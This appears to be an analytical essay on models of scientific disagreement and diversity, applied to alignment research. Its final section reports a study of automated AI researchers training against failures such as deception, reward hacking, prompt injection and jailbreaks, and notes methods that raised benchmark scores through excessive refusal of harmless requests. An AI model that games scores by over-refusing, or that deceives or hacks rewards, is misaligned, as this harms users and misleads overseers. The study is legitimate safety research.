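Suppose audits give a score out of 100, and Ana and Carla both expect the method's true score to be 60. Ana expects the audits to be unbiased, while Carla expects them to overstate the score by 20 points. Each is as unsure about the bias as about the true score. If the audits average 90, the result is 30 points higher than Ana expected. She attributes half of the difference to the method and half to bias, so she raises her estimate of the true score to 75. The result is only 10 points higher than Carla expected, so she raises her estimate to 65. They started with the same estimate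 but now differ by 10 points, and further audits of the same kind will not bring them closer.

Someone who thinks worse models get more flattering audits may lower her opinion after a good result. Suen calls this defiant learning. Two people with the same initial estimate can move in opposite directions if only one of them learns this way.

Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that shared evidence drives two people further apart exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1 for the more confident person and below 1 for the other. In one of their examples, two polling experts move further apart, without either making a mistake, when they learn which candidates won the two parties' primaries. One thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate and lowers their estimate of that party's chance of winning from 42 to 33 per cent. The other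 thinks it picked the stronger one and raises their estimate from 58 to 67 per cent.

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can push Bayesians apart on every issue at once, but that some even stronger forms of polarization are impossible for them.

### A community that shares its data but not its reading of them

Two people can stay divided over the same results. A simulation model published in 2023 examines whether it helps when scientists in a larger community discuss how to read their results. Its agents are Bayesians who want to know whether a hypothesis H is true, and they all see all the data. They disagree about the data's diagnostic value and discuss that disagreement only with agents who think roughly as they do.

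Each data point is either a one or a zero. H is in fact true, and half of the data points are ones. All the agents agree on how often ones would appear if H were false, say 70 per cent of the time. They disagree about how often ones would appear if H were true. If an agent assumes a rate of x, each data point changes her log odds (the logarithm of the odds she gives H) by an average of

½ ln(x / 0.7) + ½ ln((1 − x) / 0.3)

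This is positive when x lies between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent inside that range tends to move towards the truth, and one outside it tends to move away. The table shows four agents who start at even odds and see data in which exactly half the points are ones.

| Assumed rate of ones if H is true | Average change in log odds per data point | Belief in H after 10 points | Belief in H after 100 points |
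|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.42 | 1% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 (correct) | +0.09 | 71% | 99.98% |
| 0.6 | +0.07 | 66% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | −0.14 | 20% | 0.0001% |

A hundred shared data points therefore split the group into two confident camps. The assumption of 0.6 is wrong but does little harm, because 0.6 is still closer to the data than 0.7. The agent who assumes 0.1 compares two rates that both fit the data badly, and settles on 0.7 because it fits better than 0.1.

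By the end, she is certain of a hypothesis under which a result of 50 or fewer ones in 100 would occur about once in 45,000 tries. A real scientist would probably suspect by then that something was wrong with both of her assumptions. The agents in this model can't suspect this, so the model has the weakness that Acemoglu and colleagues found in the standard model. Economists have studied such fixed misreadings more generally. *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) gives a criterion for where people's beliefs end up when they misread information in different ways, and conditions under which their disagreement becomes entrenched.

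Discussion may save the community in the 2023 model. After each experiment, an agent looks for colleagues whose belief in H and assumed rate are close enough to her own. She replaces her assumed rate with the average of theirs and hers, then re-evaluates all the evidence so far using the new rate. The designers have in mind scientists who meet at a conference after reading the same papers.

### Why larger experiments can make things worse

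In the standard bandit models, larger batches of data help a community find the truth, but here they can prevent it from doing so. Suppose agents talk only to colleagues whose belief in H is within 60 percentage points of their own and whose assumed rate is within 0.3. After ten data points, the agent who assumes 0.8 has a 20 per cent belief in H, so she can still talk to the agents whose beliefs are at 71 and 66 per cent. Averaging her rate with theirs lowers it to 0.63, which is inside the helpful range, so the data then tend to move her towards H.

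If the first experiment has 100 data points, she is practically certain that H is false before she talks to anybody. Her view is then too far from those of the colleagues who could have corrected her, so she keeps her assumption and every later experiment reinforces it. The agent who assumes 0.1 has no colleague with a close enough view in either case, though a larger group might include someone in between.

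The main simulations had 50 agents. If H was false, ones came up at a rate of 60 per cent, which made the problem moderately difficult. The designers ran 500 simulations for each combination of settings and counted how often all the agents accepted H, all rejected it, or did neither. A run stopped when every agent was more than 99 per cent sure one way or the other, or after 5,000 rounds, a limit that only about six runs in a thousand reached.

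Larger experiments clearly made correct consensus less frequent only when the largest difference in assumed rates that agents would tolerate in the people they talked to was between 0.2 and 0.4. Most of the drop came as experiments grew from 5 to 25 data points. Less tolerant agents learned little from discussion, whatever the size of the experiments. When agents were more tolerant, those whose rates were too low talked to those whose rates were too high, and their rates converged on values in between. If nobody's initial rate was more than 0.2 from the truth, the community almost always reached the correct consensus.

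Small experiments also had drawbacks. Communities often took longer to decide, and in some settings they were more likely to agree on the wrong answer. They did so when the agents who read the data well began talking with only one of the groups that misread the data, and came to share its view. Otherwise, communities agreed on the wrong answer in under 5 per cent of runs in nearly all settings, so those that did not agree on the right answer were usually split.

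The designers also varied six settings together in 4.86 million simulations, and communities reached correct consensus in 78 per cent of them. On its own, the initial spread of assumed rates explained 23 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the difficulty of the problem explained another 14 per cent. Most of the rest came from interactions between settings. The size of the experiments had very little effect on its own, so the harm from large samples is a special case. The designers suggest that scientists meet specifically to discuss how to interpret their results, and that they become less confident when a competent colleague disagrees. They do not recommend smaller studies.

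This advice depends on the designers' assumption that the starting rates are drawn from a range centred on the correct value. The group's average was therefore nearly right from the beginning, and anything that pulled people towards it was likely to help. In the example where ones appear 70 per cent of the time if H is false, if the range were centred on 0.75, full and open discussion would bring everyone to a rate of about 0.75. Each data point would then lower the log odds of H by 0.06 on average, and the community would agree on the wrong answer. The designers say this is the first assumption they would like to relax.

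### Groups that look at different things

In the 2023 model, all the scientists see the same binary results. In the phlogiston simulation by Hallgren and colleagues, some scientists observed gas and others observed mass, and the two groups stayed divided until they shared their support for each theory as well as its predictions.

The split was so easy to resolve because the mass observers had much stronger evidence than the gas observers. Both theories predict the gas uptake that the gas observers saw, so those observations gave them little reason to prefer either theory. They seem to have favoured phlogiston because the team's version of it made a slightly sharper prediction about gas than the rival theory did, and this small advantage built up over many rounds. The theories make opposite predictions about mass, so the mass observers could distinguish them much more easily.

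Agents could not pass this evidence on by sharing predictions alone. A mass observer could report what she would expect to see if phlogiston were real, and what she would expect if oxygen were, without revealing which theory had been doing better. When agents also shared their support for the theories, the gas observers switched to oxygen, while the mass observers' views barely changed. This happened even though an agent moved only 2 per cent of the way towards an average of her colleagues' support per round, and the other group made up only 5 per cent of that average.

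In another experiment, 24 agents first saw evidence for phlogiston, and after 80 rounds the evidence began to favour oxygen. Four agents saw the change clearly, and the other 20 saw only faint signs of it. The 20 became almost certain of oxygen within the 600 rounds when agents shared their support for each theory, but not when they didn't share it. Sharing only predictions modestly improved their predictions but made them slower to adopt oxygen than no communication at all.

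Sharing support helped because the agents with the stronger evidence also had the right theory. Agents share support whether or not this is true, so confident agents with misleading evidence could presumably spread a mistake in the same way. Hallgren and colleagues ran each comparison 50 times with only two theories, both supplied in advance, and the agents did not choose what to observe. They present the results as demonstrations and don't claim to have shown that holding rival theories improves discovery.

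### Distrust of people rather than data

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) use a bandit model in which every agent sees everyone's results but trusts a result less the further its author's beliefs are from her own. This produces a split even though the agents agree on what a result would mean if it were genuine.

In one example, an agent who is 60 per cent confident in a new method tries it ten times, gets seven successes and moves up to 88 per cent. A colleague who starts at 30 per cent sees the same result. If she fully trusted it, she would move to 68 per cent, but she discounts it and reaches only 45. The gap between them has grown from 30 to 43 percentage points, so she will trust the next result even less. She also stays below 50 per cent, so she doesn't try the method herself and gets no data of her own that could correct her view.

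O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. Across all settings, half the runs ended in polarization, 40 per cent in correct consensus and 10 per cent in wrong consensus. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because the figures depend on which settings one includes. Stable polarization appeared only if distrust was strong enough for some agents to ignore others completely. With milder distrust, the communities reached agreement but took two to three times as long as communities with full trust.

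O'Connor and Weatherall's real-life example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help the same patients and read the same articles, but one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects the first of serving insurers or industry. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group review the evidence, since each side might trust people whose beliefs are closer to its own than its opponents' are.

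Removing the authors' names from the results could distinguish this mechanism from the one in the 2023 model. Agents who distrust people would have no reason to discount any results, so the split should not form. Agents who disagree about diagnostic value would be unaffected, because they never cared who produced the data. A neutral review would also do little to resolve their disagreement unless it covered how to interpret the results as well as what they were.

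### How well these models fit alignment

Alignment researchers who judge by benchmarks, behaviour or internals can mostly read the same published results, so the 2023 model matches their situation most closely. It also fits a common disagreement about whether an AI model is safe. In the earlier example of clean audits, Ben and Carla agreed that a safe model passes 95 per cent of the time, but Ben thought an unsafe one would pass 20 per cent of the time and Carla thought 90 per cent. Suppose Carla is right, the model is unsafe, and it passes 90 of 100 independent audits. Starting from even odds, Ben becomes practically certain that it is safe, while Carla's probability that it is safe falls to 11 per cent.

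The match is also weaker because the agents disagree about a single kind of data, while alignment researchers disagree about which kinds deserve attention. A researcher might give a benchmark score a high diagnostic value and a probe's reading none, and averaging her views on benchmarks with a colleague's would not change her view of probes. Developers also replace their AI models and methods often, so a hundred independent results about the same model or method are hard to get.

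The assumption that the average reading is nearly right may be the hardest to defend. Nobody has a large sample of dangerously misaligned frontier models from which to learn how often they pass a benchmark, an audit or a probe. All three groups could therefore be wrong in the same direction, for instance by underestimating how well such a model would hide its aims. Discussion would then increase their agreement without improving their accuracy.

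Hallgren and colleagues' model fits better where researchers can observe different things, as when a team inside a company can study an AI system's internals but outside evaluators can only test its behaviour. However, the agents in the model agree on what their theories and measurements mean, while alignment researchers don't always agree on what counts as aligned.

Distrust may explain some of the disagreement, particularly when a company reports on its own models and outsiders can't check the data. It poorly explains the dispute between Hubinger and Leike, who are colleagues. Their disagreement is closer to the doubt about φ that Acemoglu and colleagues study, except that in alignment the doubt is large and there are few results. All of these models assume that everyone has the same aim, so they don't cover researchers who want different things from a method.

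## Models in which scientists want different things from a method

Scientists can agree on how to read a result (φ) and still have different rewards (r), as alignment researchers do when they disagree about how much misbehaviour is tolerable.

### How differing values spread risk

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory. It should be accurate, be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, explain more than it was designed to explain, be simple, and lead to new findings. Kuhn thought scientists share these values but can legitimately apply and weigh them differently.

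Kuhn used the dispute over phlogiston as an example. Everyone accepted that the oxygen theory explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the phlogiston theory had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so a chemist had to decide which area mattered more. Hallgren and colleagues simulated this dispute as a disagreement between people who had seen different evidence, but the chemists Kuhn described could have seen all the evidence and still disagreed.

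When Copernicus proposed his sun-centred system, it was no more accurate than Ptolemy's and no easier to calculate with, and it contradicted accepted physics. It was simpler only in needing one circle per planet, instead of two, to explain the rough pattern of the planets' movements. That simplicity mattered a great deal to Kepler, who improved the system's accuracy more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn points out that nobody would have made the theory accurate if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to prefer it.

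If all scientists followed one rule, they would change theories at the same moment. A rule that made changing easy would lead them to drop each established theory before its defenders could respond to the new one, while a rule that made it hard would mean nobody worked on a new theory long enough to make it good. When scientists weigh their values differently, some develop the new theory while others stay with the old one, which spreads the community's risk. Differing values can therefore produce transient diversity without stubbornness or limited communication.

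This argument doesn't show how often an astronomer who wants accuracy will benefit from the work of one who wants simplicity. A simulation published in 2025 examines this question. Its designers call it "evaluative diversity" when scientists judge the same approaches by different but legitimate standards.

### A simulation in which scientists score approaches differently

In the simulation, an approach is a string of yes-or-no choices. For an alignment method, these might include whether to filter the training text, whether to use human feedback and whether to teach the model a written set of principles. The main runs had ten choices, which gives 1,024 possible approaches.

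A scientist gives each choice a score between 0 and 1, and her score for the whole approach is the average. The score for one choice also depends on several other choices. For example, human feedback might work well only on a model trained on filtered text. In the main runs, each score depended on five other choices, so each choice had 2⁶, or 64, possible scores, and each scientist had 640 in all. Because of these connections, changing one choice alters the scores of others, and a scientist who improves her approach one step at a time can easily get stuck.

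For each of the 640 scores, the computer tosses a coin that lands heads with probability d, the diversity coefficient. If it lands tails, all the scientists get the same random number. If it lands heads, the score is controversial, and the computer draws between two and five different numbers and gives each scientist one of them at random. When d is 0.3, about 30 per cent of the scores are controversial. Some scientists still get the same number on a controversial score, so two scientists picked at random differ on only about 20 per cent of their scores.

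In each round, every scientist changes one of her choices and keeps the change if her score goes up. She then hears about approaches from the colleagues she is linked to, and adopts the one she scores highest if it beats her own. Under partial sharing, colleagues describe only the approach they are using. Under total sharing, they also describe the one they just tried, even if they rejected it. A community's success is the average score its members give their own approaches. The designers ran each combination of settings 500 times, with 30 scientists and 150 rounds in the main runs.

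### Why mixed communities gain from sharing more

When all the scientists had the same standard, those in a ring did better in the long run than those in a complete network, which is the less-is-more effect again. In *Networks and Values*, Korf and O’Connor describe a similar model by Torsell and Korf. In that model, groups that share information more often can all settle on an approach that no small change would improve, and miss better approaches that differ more from it.

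When scientists' standards differed, the effect reversed, and mixed communities did best in a complete network with total sharing. An invented example with three choices shows why.

| Approach | Ana's score | Ben's score | Carla's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 010 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 011 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 111 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Carla uses 000 and is stuck, because no single change raises her score. Ben uses 010. Ana uses 011, tries 111, dislikes it and goes back to 011. Under partial sharing, Carla hears only about 011 and 010, and neither helps her. Under total sharing, Ana also reports 111, and Carla's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

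Now suppose that Ana and Carla both talk only to Ben. Ana tells him about 111, but he doesn't want it either, so he never uses it or describes it to Carla. If Ben had Carla's standard, he would adopt 111 and she would hear about it a round later. In a mixed community, sparse links can therefore stop useful information from ever reaching the person who needs it, rather than only delaying it as they would in a uniform one.

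Mixed communities with a complete network and total sharing outperformed even uniform communities in a ring once d reached about 0.3. The threshold depended on how hard the problem was and on how many opinions there could be about a controversial score. At d = 0.3, the mixed community lost when there were at most two opinions but won when there could be up to ten. By the same calculation, two scientists differ on about 15 per cent of their scores in the first case and 24 per cent in the second, so fairly modest differences were enough.

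Mixed communities explored more approaches, which made them less dependent on where they started and helped them most on hard problems. But they took longer to improve, and uniform communities did much better for roughly the first 30 to 40 rounds because their members could immediately copy whatever worked best. A community that had to choose a method early would therefore have done better with a single standard.

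Total sharing may also be difficult to achieve in practice. Everyone would benefit from reading about other people's failures, but writing up a failed attempt takes work and usually earns the author little credit. The designers suggest rewarding scientists for their contributions to other people's successes.

### What happens when one standard is correct

The designers then checked what would happen if only one standard were correct. They picked a scientist at random from each community and used her scores to judge everyone's approach, though the scientists still searched and chose by their own standards. Judged this way, mixed communities benefited from more sharing, but however much they shared, they never did better than uniform ones. On average, they did worse the more their members' standards differed.

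A rough calculation shows why diversity costs so much here. Suppose a scientist's approach scores S by her own standard, and she and the judge differ on a share q of their scores. On those, the judge's numbers have nothing to do with hers and average 0.5. The judge's score for her approach is therefore roughly

0.5 + (1 − q)(S − 0.5)

If a uniform community reaches 0.75 and q is 0.2, members of a mixed community would have to score above 0.81 by their own standards to beat it. Extra exploration never raised their scores enough to make up for this loss.

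Whether the main result applies to alignment therefore depends on why researchers use different success criteria. Ana may want a product that refuses harmful requests, while Carla wants a way to prevent future models from deceiving their developers. Both can succeed by their own standards, and each may benefit from a method the other rejected. But if both want to know whether a model will behave as its developers intend, benchmarks and probes are two ways of finding out. In that case one standard is correct, even if nobody knows which, and the result of the check applies. Most of the alignment disputes described earlier are of the second kind, so the simulation gives little reason to think these disputes help the field.

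The check assumes, in favour of uniform communities, that the standard they share is correct. Alignment researchers could all agree on the wrong standard. By the formula above, a uniform community that scores 0.75 by a mistaken standard would score only 0.70 by the correct one, if the two standards differ on a fifth of the scores. A mixed community whose members reach 0.78 by their own standards would score about 0.72. The designers didn't simulate this comparison, and the calculation is too rough to settle it. But it suggests that their check supports agreeing on a standard only if that standard is correct.

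The simulation also keeps part of the observable-payoff assumption. Its scientists want different things, but each knows how well an approach meets her own standard as soon as she hears about it. Carla can't tell just from hearing about a training method whether it will prevent deception in models that don't exist yet.

### How a community can lose a good method

Koh and Li (2025), in *Balanced Social Learning*, a paper they revised in October 2026, study people who have to learn from results how good a method is. There are two methods, and each is either good, with a value of 1 to everyone, or bad, with a value of 0. Each person also has a personal taste for each method, between 0 and some cap. A developer might have a taste for a method because it suits the company's products, for example. The payoff from using a method is

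common value + personal taste

People arrive one after another. Each picks the method with the highest expected payoff, which is the probability that the method is good plus her taste for it. Everyone then sees a result that is evidence only about the method she chose, and they all interpret it the same way.

Suppose the cap is 0.4, and people are almost certain that method 1 is good but give method 2 only a 0.5 probability of being good. Even someone with the strongest possible taste for method 2 and none for method 1 expects only 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 from method 2, compared with almost 1 from method 1. So nobody tries method 2 again, nobody learns any more about it, and its probability stays at 0.5.

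This can happen very quickly. Suppose both methods start at 0.5, tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the results are audits like those in the earlier example, where a clean audit triples the odds that a method is good. The table shows what happens if the first few people all choose method 1 and get clean audits.

| Clean audits of method 1 | Probability that method 1 is good | Share of people who would choose method 2 |
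|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0% |

Two clean audits of method 1 are enough to end the use of method 2. Bad audits of method 1 could bring people back to method 2, but if method 1 is good, there is a two-thirds chance that this never happens. A bad audit of one method followed by a clean audit of the other can also end the use of the first, because it leaves their probabilities at 0.25 and 0.75. If both methods are good, there is about a 48 per cent chance that the first two audits permanently end the use of one of them, which half of all later users would have preferred.

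Koh and Li prove that when everyone sees all the results, a lasting loss can arise only if both methods are good. If people settle on a bad method, they gradually learn this from its results and go back to the other one. If one method is good and the other bad, losing the bad one does no harm, because nobody's taste for it is strong enough to make up for its lower value. But if both are good, a community can be right about the method it uses and never find out that many of its members would be better off with the other.

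### When slower information helps

Learning slowly can prevent this, but only some kinds of slow learning work. Koh and Li recommend "noisy bad news", where a good method never fails a test and a bad one fails only occasionally. Each test without a failure then makes people slightly more confident in the method.

Suppose a bad method fails 1 per cent of the time. If both methods start at 0.5, it takes 219 tests without a failure to raise the probability that method 1 is good to 0.9. Until then, many people will use method 2 because it suits their tastes, so its probability rises as well. Once both methods have passed 41 tests, both probabilities are above 0.6. If both methods are good, the gap between them can then never reach 0.4, so neither can fall out of use. But if a bad method failed 90 per cent of the time, a single pass would raise the probability for method 1 to 0.91, and everyone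 would immediately drop method 2.

The general condition concerns how a result from a good method changes the log odds that the method is good. As results become weaker, the average change, called the drift, has to shrink towards zero, and the variance of the change has to shrink even faster. With noisy bad news, a good method never fails, so each result has the same effect and the variance is zero. With test scores that have normally distributed errors, the variance is always twice the drift. Making such scores less precise therefore slows learning but doesn't remove the risk that a lucky run pushes one method out. Koh and Li show that a platform could solve this problem by publishing only whether a score fell below a very low threshold.

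The starting point must also be balanced enough for confidence in both methods to rise together. It is sufficient for the starting probabilities to be equal and tastes to be symmetrical, or nearly so. Under these conditions, the chance of losing a good method falls at least exponentially as bad news becomes rarer, so learning may not need to be extremely slow.

Good news can have the opposite effect. Suppose a good method occasionally produces a breakthrough that proves it is good, while the lack of one slightly lowers the probability that a method is good. The first breakthrough raises that probability to 1 for one method, while the other method's probability is no higher than it was at the start. Koh and Li assume that both starting probabilities are below 1 minus the cap (0.6 in this example), so everyone then drops the other method. If both methods are good, the community always abandons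 one of them.

Another solution is to keep all results secret for a fixed period, then publish them and all later results. This requires someone who controls the flow of information, such as a platform or a government. In the audit example, the first 40 people would choose by taste alone, so about 20 would use each method. If both methods were good, about 15 of the 20 audits of each would come back clean, enough to make everyone more than 99.99 per cent sure of both. The length of the secret period has to be set in advance, because otherwise people could learn something from how long it lasted.

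By withholding results for long enough, the controller can bring the chance of an efficient outcome as close to 100 per cent as they like. But some people may then use a bad method for longer than they would have if they had known the results. In alignment, this could mean deploying unsafe models when evidence against them was already available.

Silence also fails if people start out so much in favour of one method that nobody uses the other, since it then produces no results for the less popular one. Let a be the higher starting probability, b the lower one and c the cap. If a − b is greater than c, the lowest possible chance of an inefficient outcome is

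b(a − b − c) / (1 − b − c)

With starting probabilities of 0.55 and 0.10 and a cap of 0.4, this is 1 per cent. The figure is small only because the two methods are rarely both good. When both are good, even the best policy loses one of them 18 per cent of the time.

In Koh and Li's model, there is no reason to slow learning down if everyone has the same tastes. One good method then serves everybody, so losing the other does no harm, and slower information would only keep people using bad methods for longer. Sparse communication did help in Zollman's simulations, where everyone also had the same aim, because a group could get stuck with a method that worked only fairly well. That can't happen to a group with uniform tastes in Koh and Li's model, where a method is either good or bad.

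Slower learning is also unnecessary when tastes are very strong. If the cap is 1 or more, some people will use each method whatever the evidence shows, so the community eventually learns about both. Restricting information is therefore useful only when tastes matter but are weaker than the difference between a good method and a bad one.

### Why the two models give different advice

In the 2025 simulation, mixed communities do better with dense sharing, while Koh and Li show that restricting information can help such communities. The models differ in what people share and in how they explore.

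| | 2025 simulation | Koh and Li |
|---|---|---|
| What people share | Descriptions of approaches | Results of using a method |
| What someone learns from it | Exactly how well the approach suits her | How likely the method is to be good for everyone |
| How people explore | They try a change every round | They learn only about the method they choose to use |
| How the community loses out | A useful approach never reaches the person it suits | People drop a good method before they understand it |

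In a mixed community, hearing about a new approach gives a scientist another option, and she adopts it only if she already knows it suits her better. She then keeps trying changes of her own. In Koh and Li's model, a good result for method 1 makes method 2 look worse by comparison without adding a new option, and if people stop using method 2, they also stop learning about it.

The two kinds of advice are therefore partly compatible. During Koh and Li's silence, everyone can see which methods others use, and only the results are secret. Alignment researchers could likewise immediately publish every method they try, including those they reject, and delay publishing how well each one worked. But the 2025 simulation assumes that a researcher can tell whether a method suits her, and she may not be able to if she reads about it without any results.

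Both models define success by what each person wants. If only the common value counted in Koh and Li's model, losing a second good method would do no harm. Similarly, diversity stopped being an advantage in the simulation once one standard was correct. So neither model gives much support for preserving differences between researchers who all want the same kind of safety.

### Earlier results on mixed preferences

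Economists had already found that differences in taste can help a community learn. Koh and Li credit a 2006 paper by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers with a similar point about very strong tastes. If each option has some people who will choose it whatever others believe, the community never abandons an option before learning about it.

Immorlica, Mao and Tzamos (2019), in *Diversity and Exploration in Social Learning*, looked for the best amount of diversity in taste. In their model, people search among many items, as students do when they choose a college, and each inspection subtracts a small amount from their payoff. An item's worth to someone is its common quality plus that person's taste for it. The team changed the share of the variation in worth that came from taste, keeping the total variation the same. When everyone had the same taste, people stopped searching once somebody had found a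 good enough item, so average welfare stayed below a fixed limit however many people searched. People couldn't learn from each other when worth depended only on taste.

Moderate diversity did better than either extreme. Among moderately diverse groups, the more diverse ones did better over a wide range of intermediate search lengths, but the less diverse ones did better in very short searches, as in the 2025 simulation, and in very long ones, by which time they had also explored enough. Diversity was especially valuable when a tiny share of items were so good that everyone would want them, because diverse groups found these items sooner.

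Mixed preferences can also make learning harder when people see what others choose but not how it turns out. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic model, in which everyone wants the same thing and has some private evidence. People eventually make the right choice if they can see each other's evidence, but if they see only each other's choices, a few early choices can outweigh each person's private evidence, and the whole group may copy a mistake.

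Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, let people in such a model want different things. Each type of person may end up with its own herd, or the result may be what they call confounded learning. In that case, beliefs settle at a point where no one can draw a decisive conclusion from past choices any longer, and people of every type keep splitting between the two options.

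Suppose developers aren't sure whether a training method makes models more cautious. Half of them want caution and half want to avoid it, and each has some private evidence about the method's effect. If it does make models more cautious, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second adopt it. If it doesn't, 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second adopt it. Either way, half of all developers adopt the method, so an outsider who doesn't know what each developer wants can't learn its effect from their choices. She could learn it if developers published their results, or if they said what they wanted from the method.

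## Experiments that score one training method in several ways

Experiments can measure how far success criteria diverge, which the models in the last two sections have to assume. A team trains a model by some method, scores the result in several ways and checks whether the scores agree. Recent results suggest that different criteria usually agree on whether a strong method beats no training, but agree much less on which of two good methods is better. Researchers in a bandit model face the second kind of choice.

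### A research programme with one visible score

The most detailed evidence comes from AI agents that did alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures. These included sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). The others were deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation and concealing uncertainty.

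Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the team's results so far, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could see. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

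Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark closes half the gap to 1. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.02 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.61, but the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02)^(1/3), or 0.25. If the model's score on any one benchmark fails to rise, the overall score is zero.

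A method also had to pass a capability check, with tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The evaluator disqualified a method if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

This setup builds the observable-payoff assumption into a research programme. Each trial produces one score, which every agent sees, treats as the measure of success and tries to raise. The agents can disagree only about which method to try next. But the team also scored some of the trained models in ways the agents never saw, so it could check whether the agents' score agreed with other measures.

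### Agreement about whether a method works

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap, as measured by the visible score. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The gains persisted when the team applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

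The team also used Petri, a tool for automated behavioural audits. One AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than no training for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is the strongest agreement in the study because the team had not used the audit scores to choose these methods.

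All ten winning methods passed the capability check, but they all made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Because the check had only 200 test items, a method usually failed only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten cases, so a developer who cares about small losses of capability could reasonably reject methods that the study counts as successes.

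### Disagreement about which method is best

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. Lower audit scores are safer.

| Place on the benchmark leaderboard | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
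| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard did much better than those at the bottom, both on the benchmarks and in the audit. Above the middle, the benchmark and audit rankings hardly match. The method that ranked first on deception did slightly worse in the audit than the middle-ranked method, though the difference is within the margin of error. The method that ranked last on deception slightly improved every benchmark score but made the model significantly worse in the audit.

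Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations for the plateau. The benchmarks may be unable to push a model any further towards what the audit measures, or small models may already be as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Or the gains may continue, but too slowly for this test to detect. Four methods per failure are too few to tell these explanations apart.

In a second comparison, benchmarks and audits rank the methods differently. The team reran the search for sycophancy and power seeking, but let agents train only with methods that a judge model rated surprising. On sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23 per cent for the best ordinary one, but it did worse in the audits and was barely better than no training. On power seeking, the best method of each kind closed 41 per cent of the gap, and the surprising one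 was far safer in the audits. Ana, who judges by benchmarks, would choose the surprising method for sycophancy and either method for power seeking. Ben, who judges by audits, would choose the ordinary method for sycophancy and the surprising one for power seeking.

### Gains that stay on one benchmark

The agreement with the hidden tests seems to depend on using several benchmarks. When one team of agents saw only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap there. On two related benchmarks the agents had not seen, the same method widened the gap by 12 per cent and closed 2 per cent of it, respectively. Yet it closed 69 per cent on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden test for prompt injection. A researcher who had checked the method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that it worked in general.

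A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Each of three teams of eight agents saw a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. Each team made good progress on its own benchmark, but its winning method produced almost no average change on the tests the team had not seen.

A model can do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 per cent of the gap. Methods that passed a check on such refusals closed 29 per cent. The method that caused the most such refusals left its model answering only 6 per cent of harmless requests, far below the 58 per cent needed to pass.

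The same conflict appeared when the agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters and used Petri to score ten kinds of failure together. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the team's scale but failed the check because it refused too much. The best version that passed reached 22 and was less safe than the first on nine of the ten failures. Someone who wants a useful product and someone who cares only about preventing harm could accept all these measurements and still choose different versions, so this disagreement is as much about r, the value of an outcome, as about φ, the reading of the evidence.

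### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

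The comparison favors the agents, and the team doesn't present it as fair. The agents could try a method, see its score and improve it, while the people submitted written proposals and never saw a result. This mattered especially for the capability check, because an agent whose method failed it could make the training gentler and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero.

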